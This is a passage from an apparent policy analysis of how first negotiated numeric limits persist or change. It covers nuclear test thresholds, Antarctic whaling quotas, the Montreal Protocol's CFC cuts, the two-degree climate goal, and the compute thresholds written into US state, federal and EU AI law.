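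The number that the two foreign ministers had agreed on was thus replaced within weeks, even though it was rounder. Gromyko appealed to the earlier agreement and lost the argument in his own delegation. An informal figure agreed between two officials evidently had much less influence than a limit that both countries had announced.

### Sixteen years without a change

The treaty limited weapons tests to 150 kilotons, and in Article I the parties undertook to continue negotiating toward a complete ban, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Two years later, they used the same limit in a second treaty, on nuclear explosions for civilian purposes such as digging canals. Each explosion could yield at most 150 kilotons, and a group of them could total up to 1,500 kilotons. A higher limit for individual civilian explosions would have left a loophole, because nobody could tell a peaceful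 explosion from a weapons test.

The 150-kiloton limit lasted even though it was not yet law and nobody could measure the tests precisely. The American Senate did not approve the treaty for many years, but from 1976 both governments said they would observe the limit anyway, without the exchange of data that their experts had considered essential. American officials accused the Soviet Union of cheating, partly because estimates of a test's size from earthquake sensors were uncertain. British seismologists calculated lower yields for the same tests, and experts eventually accepted their method. Ifft also describes an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

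In 1986, during an 18-month pause in its own testing, the Soviet Union pressed for a complete ban, which the Reagan administration rejected. Reagan offered to negotiate step by step toward ending tests, but only after the two sides had improved the monitoring of the old treaty. *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* (von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine, 1987) proposed a much lower threshold as an alternative to a complete ban.

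The new delegations in Geneva added thresholds for monitoring. Each side could measure the yield of any of the other's tests above 50 kilotons with a cable in a nearby hole, and inspect the site of any test above 35 kilotons. They kept the 150-kiloton limit on tests, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990, sixteen years after it was signed.

There is a strong case that the 150-kiloton limit lasted because it suited both governments, although its survival without legal force, through mutual accusations and a reopening of the text, also makes it look like a number that had become hard to move. Timerbaev says that by the early 1970s both countries had largely finished developing their most powerful warheads and had much less need for very large tests. The limit still ruled out some tests of the kind being done at the time, since the Soviet Union carried out at least 24 above 150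 kilotons between 1972 and 1976. After that, a limit of 150 let the American laboratories go on improving designs, which would have been harder under the 50 that Graves remembered. A government that wanted to test at 100 kilotons would have had reason to refuse a limit of 50 even if 150 had never been agreed.

### From 150 to zero

The next limit was zero, set by the treaty of 1996, which banned every nuclear explosion. Mikhail Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests in 1991, and the US Congress imposed a pause the following year. President Bill Clinton extended the pause and opened negotiations on a complete ban. During those talks, the nuclear powers still disagreed over which very small explosions to exempt, but they eventually agreed to exempt none.

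Governments never agreed on an intermediate limit such as 100, 50 or 10 kilotons, although Reagan had promised a gradual approach and members of Congress proposed lower thresholds year after year. Of the three histories, this one fits keep-or-jump best, because the limit stayed at 150 kilotons for more than two decades and then moved straight to zero, the one value that needs no justification over nearby ones. One could have predicted that end point from Schelling's argument that "none" is easier to hold than "some". But the end of the Cold War had also changed what both governments wanted, and they had stopped testing before they agreed to stop. The change in interests explains why the limit moved at all, and the prominence of zero helps explain why it moved there.

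According to Ifft, Americans were divided over the 1974 threshold in much the way that people are now divided over a first AI limit. Supporters of testing feared that the threshold would lead gradually to a complete ban, while advocates of a ban feared that it would delay one. He thinks both sides turned out to be only partly right.

The later treaty has still not entered into force because it requires ratification by 44 named countries, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Ifft pointed out that the 1974 treaty remains in force between Washington and Moscow and would apply again if either resumed testing, though he doubted that the inspectors and equipment were ready. The legally binding limit on their underground tests is therefore still 150 kilotons.

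## Environmental treaties: whaling quotas, ozone chemicals and the two-degree goal

Environmental treaties show the damage that a delay in tightening a limit can do. Governments can still lower a nuclear test limit after keeping it too high for sixteen years, but if they keep a whaling quota too high, there are fewer whales left to protect when they lower it. They kept the first post-war whaling quota almost unchanged for seventeen years. They replaced their first cut in ozone-destroying chemicals with a full phase-out in less than three years. On temperature, they added a stricter goal and kept the old one.

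### How governments arrived at 16,000 whale units

In the early 1930s, Norwegian and British companies dominated Antarctic whaling. They hunted whales mainly for oil to make soap and margarine. According to Holt, in *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*, the companies agreed to limit their catch after overproduction caused oil prices to fall sharply. They set the limit in blue whale units, each equal to one blue whale or the number of smaller whales that yielded roughly as much oil, such as two fin whales or six sei whales. The limit was 18,584 units for the 1932/33 season and 17,074 for the next, after which the companies' cooperation broke down.

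Governments set their own first limit in 1944, when the war had stopped most whaling. Norway proposed 16,000 units, the United States 15,000 and Britain 20,000. Holt reports that they all thought it more important to establish the principle of a total limit than to find the right number. The scientists who arrived at 16,000 reasoned that it would halve the 1937/38 catch and assumed that the whales had recovered somewhat during the war, but they did not know how many whales there were. The Norwegian scientist admitted that if the guess was too high, "whaling will soon be a thing of the past".

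Governments intended the limit of 16,000 units as an emergency measure. Under the *Protocol Amending The 1937 International Agreement For The Regulation Of Whaling* (1944), it applied only to the first season after whaling resumed, unless they agreed otherwise. In 1945, the soap and margarine company Unilever asked for 20,000 units. But governments wrote 16,000 into the rules of the permanent whaling convention they signed in 1946, and the International Whaling Commission, which the convention created, kept that number without debate at its first meeting in 1949. The number's prominence probably helped it survive, because without an agreement in 1946 there would have been no limit, and Unilever was not alone in wanting a higher one.

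### Why the quota stayed near 15,000

The quota restrained the whalers at first. In each of the Commission's first three seasons, the fleets reached 16,000 units before the season was due to end. In the fourth, they caught only 14,855. The Commission then lowered the limit to 15,500, which was still more than that catch.

| Season | Limit, in units | Scientists' estimate or advice | Reported catch |
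|---|---|---|---|
| 1951/52 | 16,000 | none | 16,006 |
| 1953/54 | 15,500 | none | 15,439 |
| 1955/56 | 15,000 | 14,500, though 11,000 to 12,000 might be sustainable | 14,874 |
| 1958/59 | 15,000 | lower, without a figure | 15,301 |
| 1962/63 | 15,000 | new assessment under way | 11,306 |
| 1963/64 | 10,000 | under 2,500 for fin whales, no blue whales or humpbacks | 8,429 |
| 1965/66 | 4,500 | about 2,500, unless later cuts became binding | 4,089 |
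| 1967/68 | 3,200 | 3,100 to 3,600 for fin and sei whales | 2,804 |

In 1954, the Commission's scientists thought whalers could sustainably take 11,000 to 12,000 units a year. They recommended 14,500 because they expected the Commission to refuse a larger cut. The existing quota limited how large a cut they dared to recommend, though it had not biased their estimate. The Commission took two years to accept even 14,500.

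The Commission's voting rules made larger cuts difficult. A change needed three quarters of the votes, and a government that objected within 90 days was exempt from it. Other governments then had more time to object, and they usually did, because otherwise they would have hunted under a stricter limit than a competitor. In 1956, the Commission set a limit of 14,500 for the coming season and a maximum of 15,000 for any season, so 15,000 became the fallback. When members voted for 14,500 again in 1958, all five countries with Antarctic fleets objected, and the limit returned to 15,000. The UK Foreign Office's *Schedule to the International Whaling Convention, 1946* (1959) records the objections in a footnote.

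At the same meeting, the Netherlands proposed returning to 16,000 units and leaving humpbacks out of the count. The Commission had abandoned that original limit five years earlier, but it was still the obvious number for a dissatisfied government to request.

The whaling companies also had a financial reason to resist cuts, as the mathematician Colin Clark showed in the 1970s. If a whale population grows by 5 percent a year and money invested elsewhere earns 10 percent, a company makes more by killing the whales, selling the oil and investing the proceeds than by leaving the whales to breed. Companies would therefore have had little interest in a sustainable quota even if they could have trusted each other not to cheat. On this account, the quota stayed high because it was profitable, and companies would have resisted deep cuts whatever number governments had chosen in 1944.

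The whaling record contradicts the prediction that negotiators either keep the first limit or jump to another prominent number. Governments lowered the limit in steps of 500 units, or about 3 percent, and the later limits of 4,500, 3,200 and 2,300 were not prominent numbers either. As with the nuclear warhead ceilings, governments had something to compare a proposal with, in this case the latest catch and the scientists' estimates.

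### What finally moved the quota

In 1959, Norway and the Netherlands left the Commission in a dispute over national shares of the quota. The Netherlands had only one factory ship, a large vessel for processing whales, so a smaller share could put it out of business. To bring both countries back, the Commission voted in 1960 to suspend the total limit for two seasons, although Japan and the Soviet Union objected at first. The five whaling countries then set their own limits, which added up to about 17,800 units for 1961/62.

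Although the season was longer and there were more ships, the fleets caught 15,253 units, 7 percent less than the year before, because whales had become scarce. In 1962, the five countries signed an agreement on shares, and the Commission's limit of 15,000 units applied again by default.

The Commission had also asked three scientists to assess the stocks. In 1963, they reported that whalers could sustainably take only about 5,000 fin whales a year, or 2,500 units, and that blue whales and humpbacks were in danger of extinction. Some members proposed a limit of 4,000 units, while Japan and the Soviet Union proposed 10,000. Many delegates who wanted 4,000 voted for 10,000 because they expected the whaling countries to object to anything lower, which would have restored the old limit of 15,000. The old limit made tightening harder because it was the legal fallback, much as in the example of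 three governments renegotiating a compute ceiling.

The 1963 decision also changed what would happen if members later failed to agree on a limit. The old rule had set 15,000 units "in 1962/63 or in any subsequent season", but the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* replaced it with 10,000 for 1963/64 alone. So when members could not agree on a number in 1964, there was no limit. The whaling countries promised to stay within 8,000 units, and the Norwegian fleet caught only 57 percent of its share. In May 1965, the Commission unanimously adopted 4,500 units for the next season. According to the Marine Mammal Commission, an American government agency, the new rule also provided for further reductions to bring the catch below the sustainable yield by 1967/68.

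The largest cut in the quota's history thus came after the old number had stopped being the fallback, as we would expect from Romer and Rosenthal's model. But the whales were also running out, and some of the countries that would have lost most had left. Britain and the Netherlands had sold their last ships to Japan, which took over their shares. Holt quotes the whaling historians Tønnessen and Johnsen, who wrote that the Commission lowered the limit only when whalers had proved unable to fill it, and the figures in the table largely support this.

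Whalers also broke the limit in secret. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, estimate that Soviet fleets killed about 338,000 whales in the Antarctic and reported about 186,000. The fleets killed almost 49,000 humpbacks and reported fewer than 3,000. A lower quota would not have prevented these catches without foreign inspectors on the ships, and whaling countries did not start an observer scheme until 1972.

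The blue whale unit outlasted the original quota. A blue whale counted the same as two fin whales however rare it had become, so crews had a strong incentive to kill any blue whale they met. Scientists had asked for separate limits for each species since the 1950s, but the Commission did not drop the unit until 1972, forty years after the companies had devised it to manage the oil market. In 1982, the Commission voted to set all commercial whaling quotas to zero. By then, most of the countries that had once hunted in the Antarctic had stopped, and many members had never hunted whales there.

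### Half of the CFCs, then all of them

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects life from ultraviolet light. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut CFCs, although scientists were still arguing over how much damage the chemicals had done.

The first numbers came partly from a mediator. After informal talks in Brussels that June, the executive director of UNEP, the United Nations Environment Programme, filled in all the figures for the main article of UNEP's draft. The draft already measured the limits against each country's 1986 level. The final text, published in Britain by the foreign ministry, FCDO (1990), required each country to reduce its use of CFCs to 50 percent of its 1986 level from July 1998. The American government had wanted to go much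 further, and the European Community less far.

The 50 percent cut applied unless the parties decided otherwise by a large majority. Governments that wanted to stop at a smaller cut would have had to win a vote, whereas in the whaling commission the governments that wanted a cut had to win the vote.

In London in June 1990, the parties replaced the 50 percent cut with a full phase-out, keeping 50 percent only as an interim step for 1995. The London text, published by UNEP, sets CFC use at zero from 2000 and commits the parties to a review in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule". At that review, in Copenhagen, they removed the 50 percent step and brought the phase-out date forward to 1996 for industrialised countries, while developing countries had longer.

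Much of the first deal outlasted the number:

| Part of the 1987 deal | What happened to it by 1992 |
|---|---|
| 50 percent cut from 1998 | replaced by a full phase-out |
| 1986 as the base year | kept for the chemicals on the first list |
| List of controlled chemicals | kept and extended |
| Procedure for adjusting the cuts | used in 1990 and 1992 |

The base year survived because it gave each country a figure to cut from. It favoured countries that had used a lot of CFCs in 1986, since halving their use still left them with a large amount. A full phase-out mostly ended that advantage, because every country's limit became zero. The London text kept 1986 only as the basis for an exception that let producers make up to 15 percent of that year's output to supply developing countries.

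The adjustment procedure allowed the parties to deepen the cuts without a new treaty. They had to seek consensus first, but could decide by a two-thirds majority if that failed, and no country could exempt itself by objecting. The third edition of the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* explains that the Copenhagen adjustments bind all parties from 22 September 1993. It prints the new limits in place of the 1987 wording, so a delegate who opened it in 1993 would not have found the original cut in the article on CFCs.

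New evidence and changes in industry also helped to change the number. British scientists had reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, but scientists had not yet settled its cause when governments signed the protocol. In March 1988, an international panel organised by NASA concluded that CFCs were mainly responsible, and that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere. Later that month, DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them. Chemical companies were developing substitutes to sell to the same customers, and some electronics firms found they could clean circuit boards without CFCs.

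It is hard to say how much the first limit contributed to the full phase-out. The 50 percent cut may have made the phase-out cheaper, because companies had a better reason to invest in substitutes once they knew that the market for CFCs would shrink by half. But the evidence from Antarctica would have put governments under pressure even if they had signed nothing in 1987. The 50 percent figure did not hold back the second round. Governments moved the limit to zero, as keep-or-jump would predict, although they did so through interim steps.

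The timing may have mattered too. The parties abandoned the 50 percent cut eight years before it was due to take effect, so no company had built a business around it. But whalers had bought ships and hired crews for a quota of about 15,000 units, and each reduction took away something they already had.

### Two degrees

The goal of limiting global warming to 2°C above pre-industrial levels has never set a limit for any one country, and a country that emits too much faces no penalty under it. Yet it has shaped climate talks for decades. *Three views of two degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) traces the goal to papers that the economist William Nordhaus wrote in the 1970s. Nordhaus suggested, as a first approximation, that warming of more than 2 or 3 degrees would take the climate outside the range of the last several hundred thousand years. He called his way of setting the standard "deeply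 unsatisfactory", and told one of the Jaegers in 2010 that he had forgotten proposing it.

In 1990, an international advisory group presented 2 degrees as a point beyond which the risks to ecosystems would grow rapidly. A German advisory council reached the same figure in 1995 by a different method. It estimated that the highest global average temperature of the recent geological past was 16.1°C and added half a degree of tolerance, which gave 16.6. The average at the time was 15.3, which left room for 1.3 degrees of warming on top of the 0.7 that had already occurred, for a total of 2. A tolerance of 0.3 degrees would have given a limit of 1.8. Pielke notes in *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered* that the researchers behind this approach later described all their numerical results as provisional.

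The European Union adopted the 2-degree goal in 1996, and in 2005 it added the argument that the benefits would exceed the costs. Jaeger and Jaeger checked the figures it cited and found that tightening the goal from 2.5 to 2 degrees would avoid damage worth about 0.5 percent of world output in 2100 and cost about 0.07 percent. On those figures, the best goal would have been much stricter, perhaps 1 degree or even 0.5. Nordhaus, using his own cost estimates, came to favour about 3.5 degrees. The goal stayed at 2 degrees while its supporters changed their reasons for it, as one would expect if they kept it partly because it was already prominent.

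Jaeger and Jaeger conclude that the 2-degree goal is best seen as a focal point. They compare it with the 50 km/h speed limit in many European towns. Nobody can show that 50 is exactly the right limit, rather than 47 or 53, but drivers need one limit, and 50 is easy to agree on. The world may well warm by more than 2 degrees, but on this view that is no more an argument against the goal than speeding is against a speed limit. They consider 2 degrees a much better focal point than 1.5, but allow that governments might replace it after some decades of experience.

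Governments changed the two-degree goal within five years of formally adopting it. Small island states, some of which could lose much of their land to rising seas, had pressed for 1.5 degrees at the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009. Governments adopted 2 degrees in 2010 but agreed to review whether it was strict enough. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, they kept the 2-degree figure, undertaking to hold warming "well below" it, and added a commitment to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5 degrees.

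The recognition of 1.5 degrees fits the theory of focal points better than it fits the ranking of 2 over 1.5. The world had already warmed by about 1 degree, so a 1-degree goal was out of reach, and 1.5 was almost the only recognisable number between that and the existing goal of 2. The island states also had arguments and allies. Because there was no single best number, a group of small countries could win recognition for a second goal, and many governments and campaigners have since treated 1.5 degrees as the main one.

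Governments gave up little by making the change because neither number required any particular country to cut its emissions. Each country's obligations depend on its own pledge, and the pledges that governments brought to Paris were too weak to limit warming to 2 degrees, let alone 1.5. The Paris rule that each new pledge must go beyond the last does not apply to the temperature goal.

### What made tightening easier

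| | Whaling quota | Ozone chemicals | Temperature goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of tightening | immediate loss of catch, for ships with few other uses | fell as companies developed substitutes | almost none until countries act on it |
| Who could block it | in practice, any whaling country | a group with more than a third of the votes | any determined government, since the parties decide by consensus |
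| Stricter prominent number | 10,000, and zero | zero | 1.5°C |
| How the change was made | yearly vote, with a right to object | adjustment binding on all parties | new treaty text |
| Fate of the first number | cut by less than 10 percent in 17 years | replaced before it took effect | kept beside a stricter one |

All three cases had a prominent stricter number available, so this cannot explain why the whaling quota fell so slowly. Zero was as easy to recognise in 1954 as in 1982, but the whaling countries would not consider it while their fleets were profitable.

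The whaling and ozone agreements differed in both the cost of tightening limits and the power to block it, so the two effects are hard to separate. Whaling companies had few other uses for their ships, and their governments could opt out of any cut. CFC makers had other products to sell, and their governments could not opt out without leaving the treaty. The difference in costs probably mattered more, because the parties to the Montreal Protocol reached their decisions in London and Copenhagen by consensus, without using the two-thirds vote to overrule anyone. The possibility of a vote may still have discouraged a small group of reluctant governments from holding out. If the protocol had used the whaling commission's rules, one government's objection could have tempted its competitors to object too.

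If the cost matters most, a compute ceiling would be easier to lower when developers have other ways to make money, such as selling services based on models they have already trained. It would be harder to lower once they had built data centres that only larger training runs could fill. A schedule of cuts that starts some years after signing would give them time to plan, as the 1987 Montreal Protocol did for CFC makers.

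In both the whaling and the ozone treaties, the method of counting lasted longer than the first number. The Montreal Protocol weighted each chemical by how much ozone it destroys, so the total tracked the harm governments wanted to prevent. The blue whale unit weighted whales by how much oil they yielded, and it kept rewarding crews for killing the rarest whales long after scientists had objected. Counting computing operations is closer to the whale unit, because it measures something easy to count rather than the danger itself. If the pattern holds, the rules for counting operations deserve at least as much care in a first AI agreement as the choice between a threshold of 10^24 and one of 10^25.

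## The numbers already written into AI law

Governments have not yet agreed on an international limit for AI, but since 2023 some have written compute numbers into their own law. The two most influential are the trigger thresholds of 10^26 operations in a US executive order and 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act. They are a weaker test than a treaty of how a first limit shapes later negotiations, because the same parties have never renegotiated either number. The US number is still informative because it lost its legal force within fifteen months, so if lawmakers kept using it after that, it was not because it was the legal default.

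### A number meant to be temporary

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies developing the most powerful AI models to tell the government how they protected those models from theft and what safety tests had found (Federal Register, 2023). The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to define which models these duties covered and to update the definition regularly. "Until such technical conditions are defined", the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

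The clause gives no reason for choosing 10^26, though it fits the order's other figures. Owners had to report any computing cluster that could perform 10^20 operations per second, and such a cluster would take a million seconds, or just under twelve days, to reach 10^26 at full speed. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues reproduce the order's definition of a dangerous model in a collection of legal definitions of AI. The definition concerns abilities such as helping non-experts to make biological weapons, and does not mention compute. The government did not yet have a test for such abilities, and used the compute number as a substitute.

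President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

### How 10^26 outlived the order

By then, the number had already appeared in a California bill. In 2024, Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a large model and to be able to shut it down. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis written for legislators, the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It also covered versions of those models retrained with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The committee described the targeted models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

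Wiener's bill also took its definition of a computing cluster from the executive order. Both used nearly the same words, with the same capacity of 10^20 operations per second and the same network speed of 100 gigabits per second.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that rules covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report cited the EU's threshold of 10^25 and the other criteria that European regulators may consider. The group urged lawmakers to keep the ability to update the numbers and, if necessary, to replace compute with another measure.

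Wiener's next bill, SB 53, used 10^26 again. In *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing that July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that this was ten times the EU figure and matched one of the thresholds in SB 1047, but did not argue that 10^26 was a better sign of danger than 10^25. In his own statement, Wiener explained the number by the companies it would cover, which were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the most advanced models. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, eight months after the federal order was revoked.

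New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, also with a threshold of 10^26, and the governor signed an amended version in December. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers developments up to June 2026, describes the order's threshold as still the reference point for most state bills. One exception is Michigan's H.B. 4668, which counts only what developers spend on computing.

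The federal government has turned to another measure. In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine their most advanced models before release. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order does not define these models. It left the definition to a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyber operations, due by 1 August. Interest in such a review had grown after the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The review is voluntary, so the test does not trigger any legal duty, but it shows that an old number can become irrelevant without a vote to change it once officials have a more direct way to judge the danger.

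### The money tests moved instead

While 10^26 stayed the same, lawmakers repeatedly changed the conditions beside it. Most of these were amounts of money, meant to spare small companies.

| Text | Money test | Effect on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | none | starting point |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | training cost above $100 million | narrower |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | training cost above $100 million, or $5 million for distilled models | narrower than the order for large models, wider for some small ones |
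| SB 53 after amendments, July 2025 | yearly revenue above $100 million | narrower than the version of 8 July, which had no money test |
| SB 53 as signed, September 2025 | yearly revenue above $500 million for the full duties, none for basic ones | narrower for the full duties, wider for the basic ones |
| RAISE Act as signed, December 2025 | yearly revenue above $500 million | narrower for small companies and distilled models |
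| Federal draft, June 2026 | yearly revenue above $500 million for the main duties | narrower than California's basic duties |

The $100 million threshold in SB 1047 referred to the price of the training computation at average cloud rates when training began. Starting in 2027, regulators could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million. The committee stressed this to reassure smaller developers.

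In July 2025, the committee added a $100 million test to SB 53 for the same purpose, but applied it to a company's yearly revenue instead of a model's training cost. These are quite different quantities, so $100 million is unlikely to be the right figure for both. The committee may have chosen it because it was familiar, although a legislator looking for a round figure could have picked it anyway.

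By September, the revenue test had risen to $500 million. The committee's second *SB 53* (2025) analysis lists this among several changes that narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. Another change broadened the bill by giving developers with less revenue basic duties, such as publishing a short report on each new model and reporting serious incidents. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earned $300 million a year would have had the full duties under the July version, but has only the basic ones under the final law. If it earned $50 million, it would have had no duties under the July version, but now has the basic ones.

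The final law also counts computation more broadly. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the threshold of 10^26 operations covers later modifications as well as the original training run. A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train and 3 × 10^25 to modify is therefore above the threshold, although neither figure alone would reach it. Lawmakers can tighten a threshold this way without changing the number.

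New York's first version also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the output of larger ones, if their computing cost exceeded $5 million. CSIS thinks the clause was a response to DeepSeek-R1, a capable Chinese model whose developer reported a cost of about $6 million. New York dropped the clause before the governor signed and replaced its cost test with California's revenue test. Because New York had already passed its own figures, the move to California's was deliberate. Massachusetts put the same test in its bill.

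The $500 million figure has since reached Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Its main duties fall on large developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that the draft, unlike the state laws, sets a revenue test for the smaller developers in the lower tier, so fewer of them would have any duties. The draft would also stop states from regulating model development for three years, so its definitions would replace theirs during that time.

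The reach of a dollar threshold changes even if nobody amends it. If a training run costs $150 million and the price of computation falls by a quarter each year, the same run will cost about $84 million after two years, and a $100 million cost test will no longer cover it. A $500 million revenue test covers more developers each year while the industry grows. When New York replaced its cost test with a revenue test, it exempted companies that earn little, but it also removed a loophole that falling prices would have opened for large ones.

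### How Europe arrived at 10^25

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before chatbots were widely used. Its rules depended on what a system was for, which did not suit models that people can use for almost anything. Lenhart and colleagues describe how the three EU institutions disagreed about these models until the last minute. The European Parliament wanted disclosure duties for all of them, while the Council, which represents the member governments, preferred a voluntary code. The Commission proposed heavier duties for only the most capable models, and the final law is tiered in this way.

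Under the Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its provider must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. CSIS reports that the American threshold served as a benchmark for the European negotiators, who were working on this part of the law at around the same time. They used the same measure and also chose a power of ten, but set the limit ten times lower. The American threshold evidently did not prevent lawmakers who wanted to cover more models from choosing a stricter limit.

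The Commission can change the figure without a new law. Under Article 51 of the Act, it can adopt a delegated act for reasons such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, and the change takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. If the Commission does nothing, the threshold stays at 10^25. It can also designate a single model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on factors such as the size of the model's training data, its test results and its number of users. A scientific panel can alert it to such models. Because the Commission can deal with a dangerous small model this way, changing the threshold is less urgent.

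The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 added a lower figure. A model that generates language, images or video counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations, which the Commission considered typical for a model with a billion parameters. This is only an indication, so a model above the figure may not count and one below it may. Because the figure is in guidance, the Commission can revise it alone, though Lenhart and colleagues expect its revisions to lag slightly behind the technology. The US order had used 10^23 for biological models, but the two choices seem unrelated, and some coincidences are bound to occur when lawmakers choose from a few round powers of ten.

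CSIS still gave 10^25 as the threshold for the heavier duties in its June 2026 comparison. The EU has since amended the Act to simplify it, and the amendments came into force on 27 July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes later deadlines for high-risk uses of AI and new bans on AI-generated intimate imagery, neither of which affects the 10^25 threshold.

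### What a fixed number does as training improves

As training methods improve, a fixed compute threshold stops matching the level of ability lawmakers had in mind. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, if training a model takes 10^26 operations, training an equally capable one two years later takes only about 1.1 × 10^25.

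*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. The table applies this range to a model that needed 10^26 operations in October 2023, when Biden signed the order.

| The computation needed halves every | October 2025 | October 2026 | Time until 10^25 is enough |
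|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 8 months | 1.25 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 2.2 years |
| 5 months | 3.6 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |

On the central estimate, a developer could now build a model as capable as those Biden's order was meant to cover while staying below both the EU's and California's thresholds. On the slowest estimate, such a model would still exceed the EU's threshold but not California's. These estimates assume that progress continued at the same rate after 2023, which the data cannot confirm.

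For a ceiling, such as the ones in proposals for an international limit, this drift always means loosening. A trigger threshold also drifts the other way, because companies spend more on training and more of the largest models cross it. In June 2024, the California committee knew of no model that SB 1047 would cover. By May 2026, according to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. The true numbers may well be higher, since companies reveal little about training and Epoch has to estimate.

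At the same time, the threshold misses a growing number of capable models that needed less computation. Lenhart and colleagues warn that it may also give developers a reason to stay just below it by improving their data or methods, without making the model any safer. The duties then apply to more companies with large budgets but to a smaller share of the models that could do a given kind of harm.

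If the computation needed to reach a given capability fell threefold a year, lawmakers should have lowered the threshold to about 1.2 × 10^25 by the time Newsom signed SB 53 to cover models as capable as those the executive order had targeted. To cover only the few companies at the frontier, they would eventually have to raise it. The committee gave more weight to covering only those companies, although it acknowledged that the computation needed for a dangerous model might fall. CSIS likewise describes pressure in both directions, since lawmakers might raise the threshold to 10^27 if large models prove harmless for long enough, or lower it if small models become capable enough. If the two pressures are about equally strong, 10^26 can stay in place even if no one is attached to it.

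### What a legislature can do about the drift

California made the number harder to change as the bill progressed. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required the Attorney General, by 2027, to write a new definition of the companies covered and then update it every year. Until then, 10^26 would have remained in force. This power was lopsided, because the Attorney General could not have extended the law to poorly funded developers, or to those far behind the frontier, without the legislature's permission. If small models had become dangerous, the Attorney General could only have reported this and proposed a remedy.

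The September version removed the power. The state's Department of Technology now recommends changes once a year, and the legislature decides whether to make them. The department may recommend replacing compute with a measure of ability. But if the legislature does not act, the threshold stays at 10^26, just as a treaty ceiling would stay in place if the parties could not agree. In the European Union, the Commission can propose a change, and opponents in the Parliament or the Council need a majority to stop it. The threshold should therefore be easier to change in Europe, but so far it has not changed there either.

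### Why lawmakers kept the same number

The 10^26 threshold seems to have survived because it was a focal point. It had no legal force after January 2025, Governor Newsom had objected to judging models by their size, and the experts he consulted had drawn attention to 10^25. Lawmakers in at least two states chose 10^26 anyway. Many people also seem to know the number better than they know what it measures. Both of the committee's SB 53 analyses and the CSIS comparison describe the threshold in operations per second, although the laws refer to total operations. A threshold of 10^26 operations per second would be a million times the executive order's speed threshold for computing clusters.

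However, there are simpler explanations, and documents support each of them. The first is that copying saves work. Wiener wrote both California bills, and the committee said that SB 53 drew on SB 1047. The repeated definition of a cluster in SB 1047 also suggests copying, since few people would independently choose a network speed of 100 gigabits per second. Copying explains how 10^26 came to be in both bills. It explains less convincingly why the number stayed in SB 53 through later amendments, when lawmakers rewrote much of the rest.

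Another explanation is that companies and legislators want the same rules everywhere. SB 1047 would have required regulators to consider widely accepted national and international standards when updating the threshold, and the July version of SB 53 would have required the Attorney General to consider similar thresholds elsewhere. According to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, supporters of the federal draft argue that a single national baseline would reduce fragmentation. New York's switch to the $500 million test fits this explanation best, because the state gave up figures that its legislature had already passed.

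Harmonisation and focal points are hard to tell apart here, because a lawmaker who wants to match other states has to guess which number they will use, and the natural guess is the number everyone already knows. Schelling's theory also covers cases in which nobody can communicate, but these lawmakers could. CSIS reports that state legislators coordinated their bills, and that many of the same experts, companies and campaigners took part in California and in Brussels. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then helped lead work on the EU's code of practice. The American and European numbers still remained ten times apart, so sharing experts was not enough alone to lead governments to share a number.

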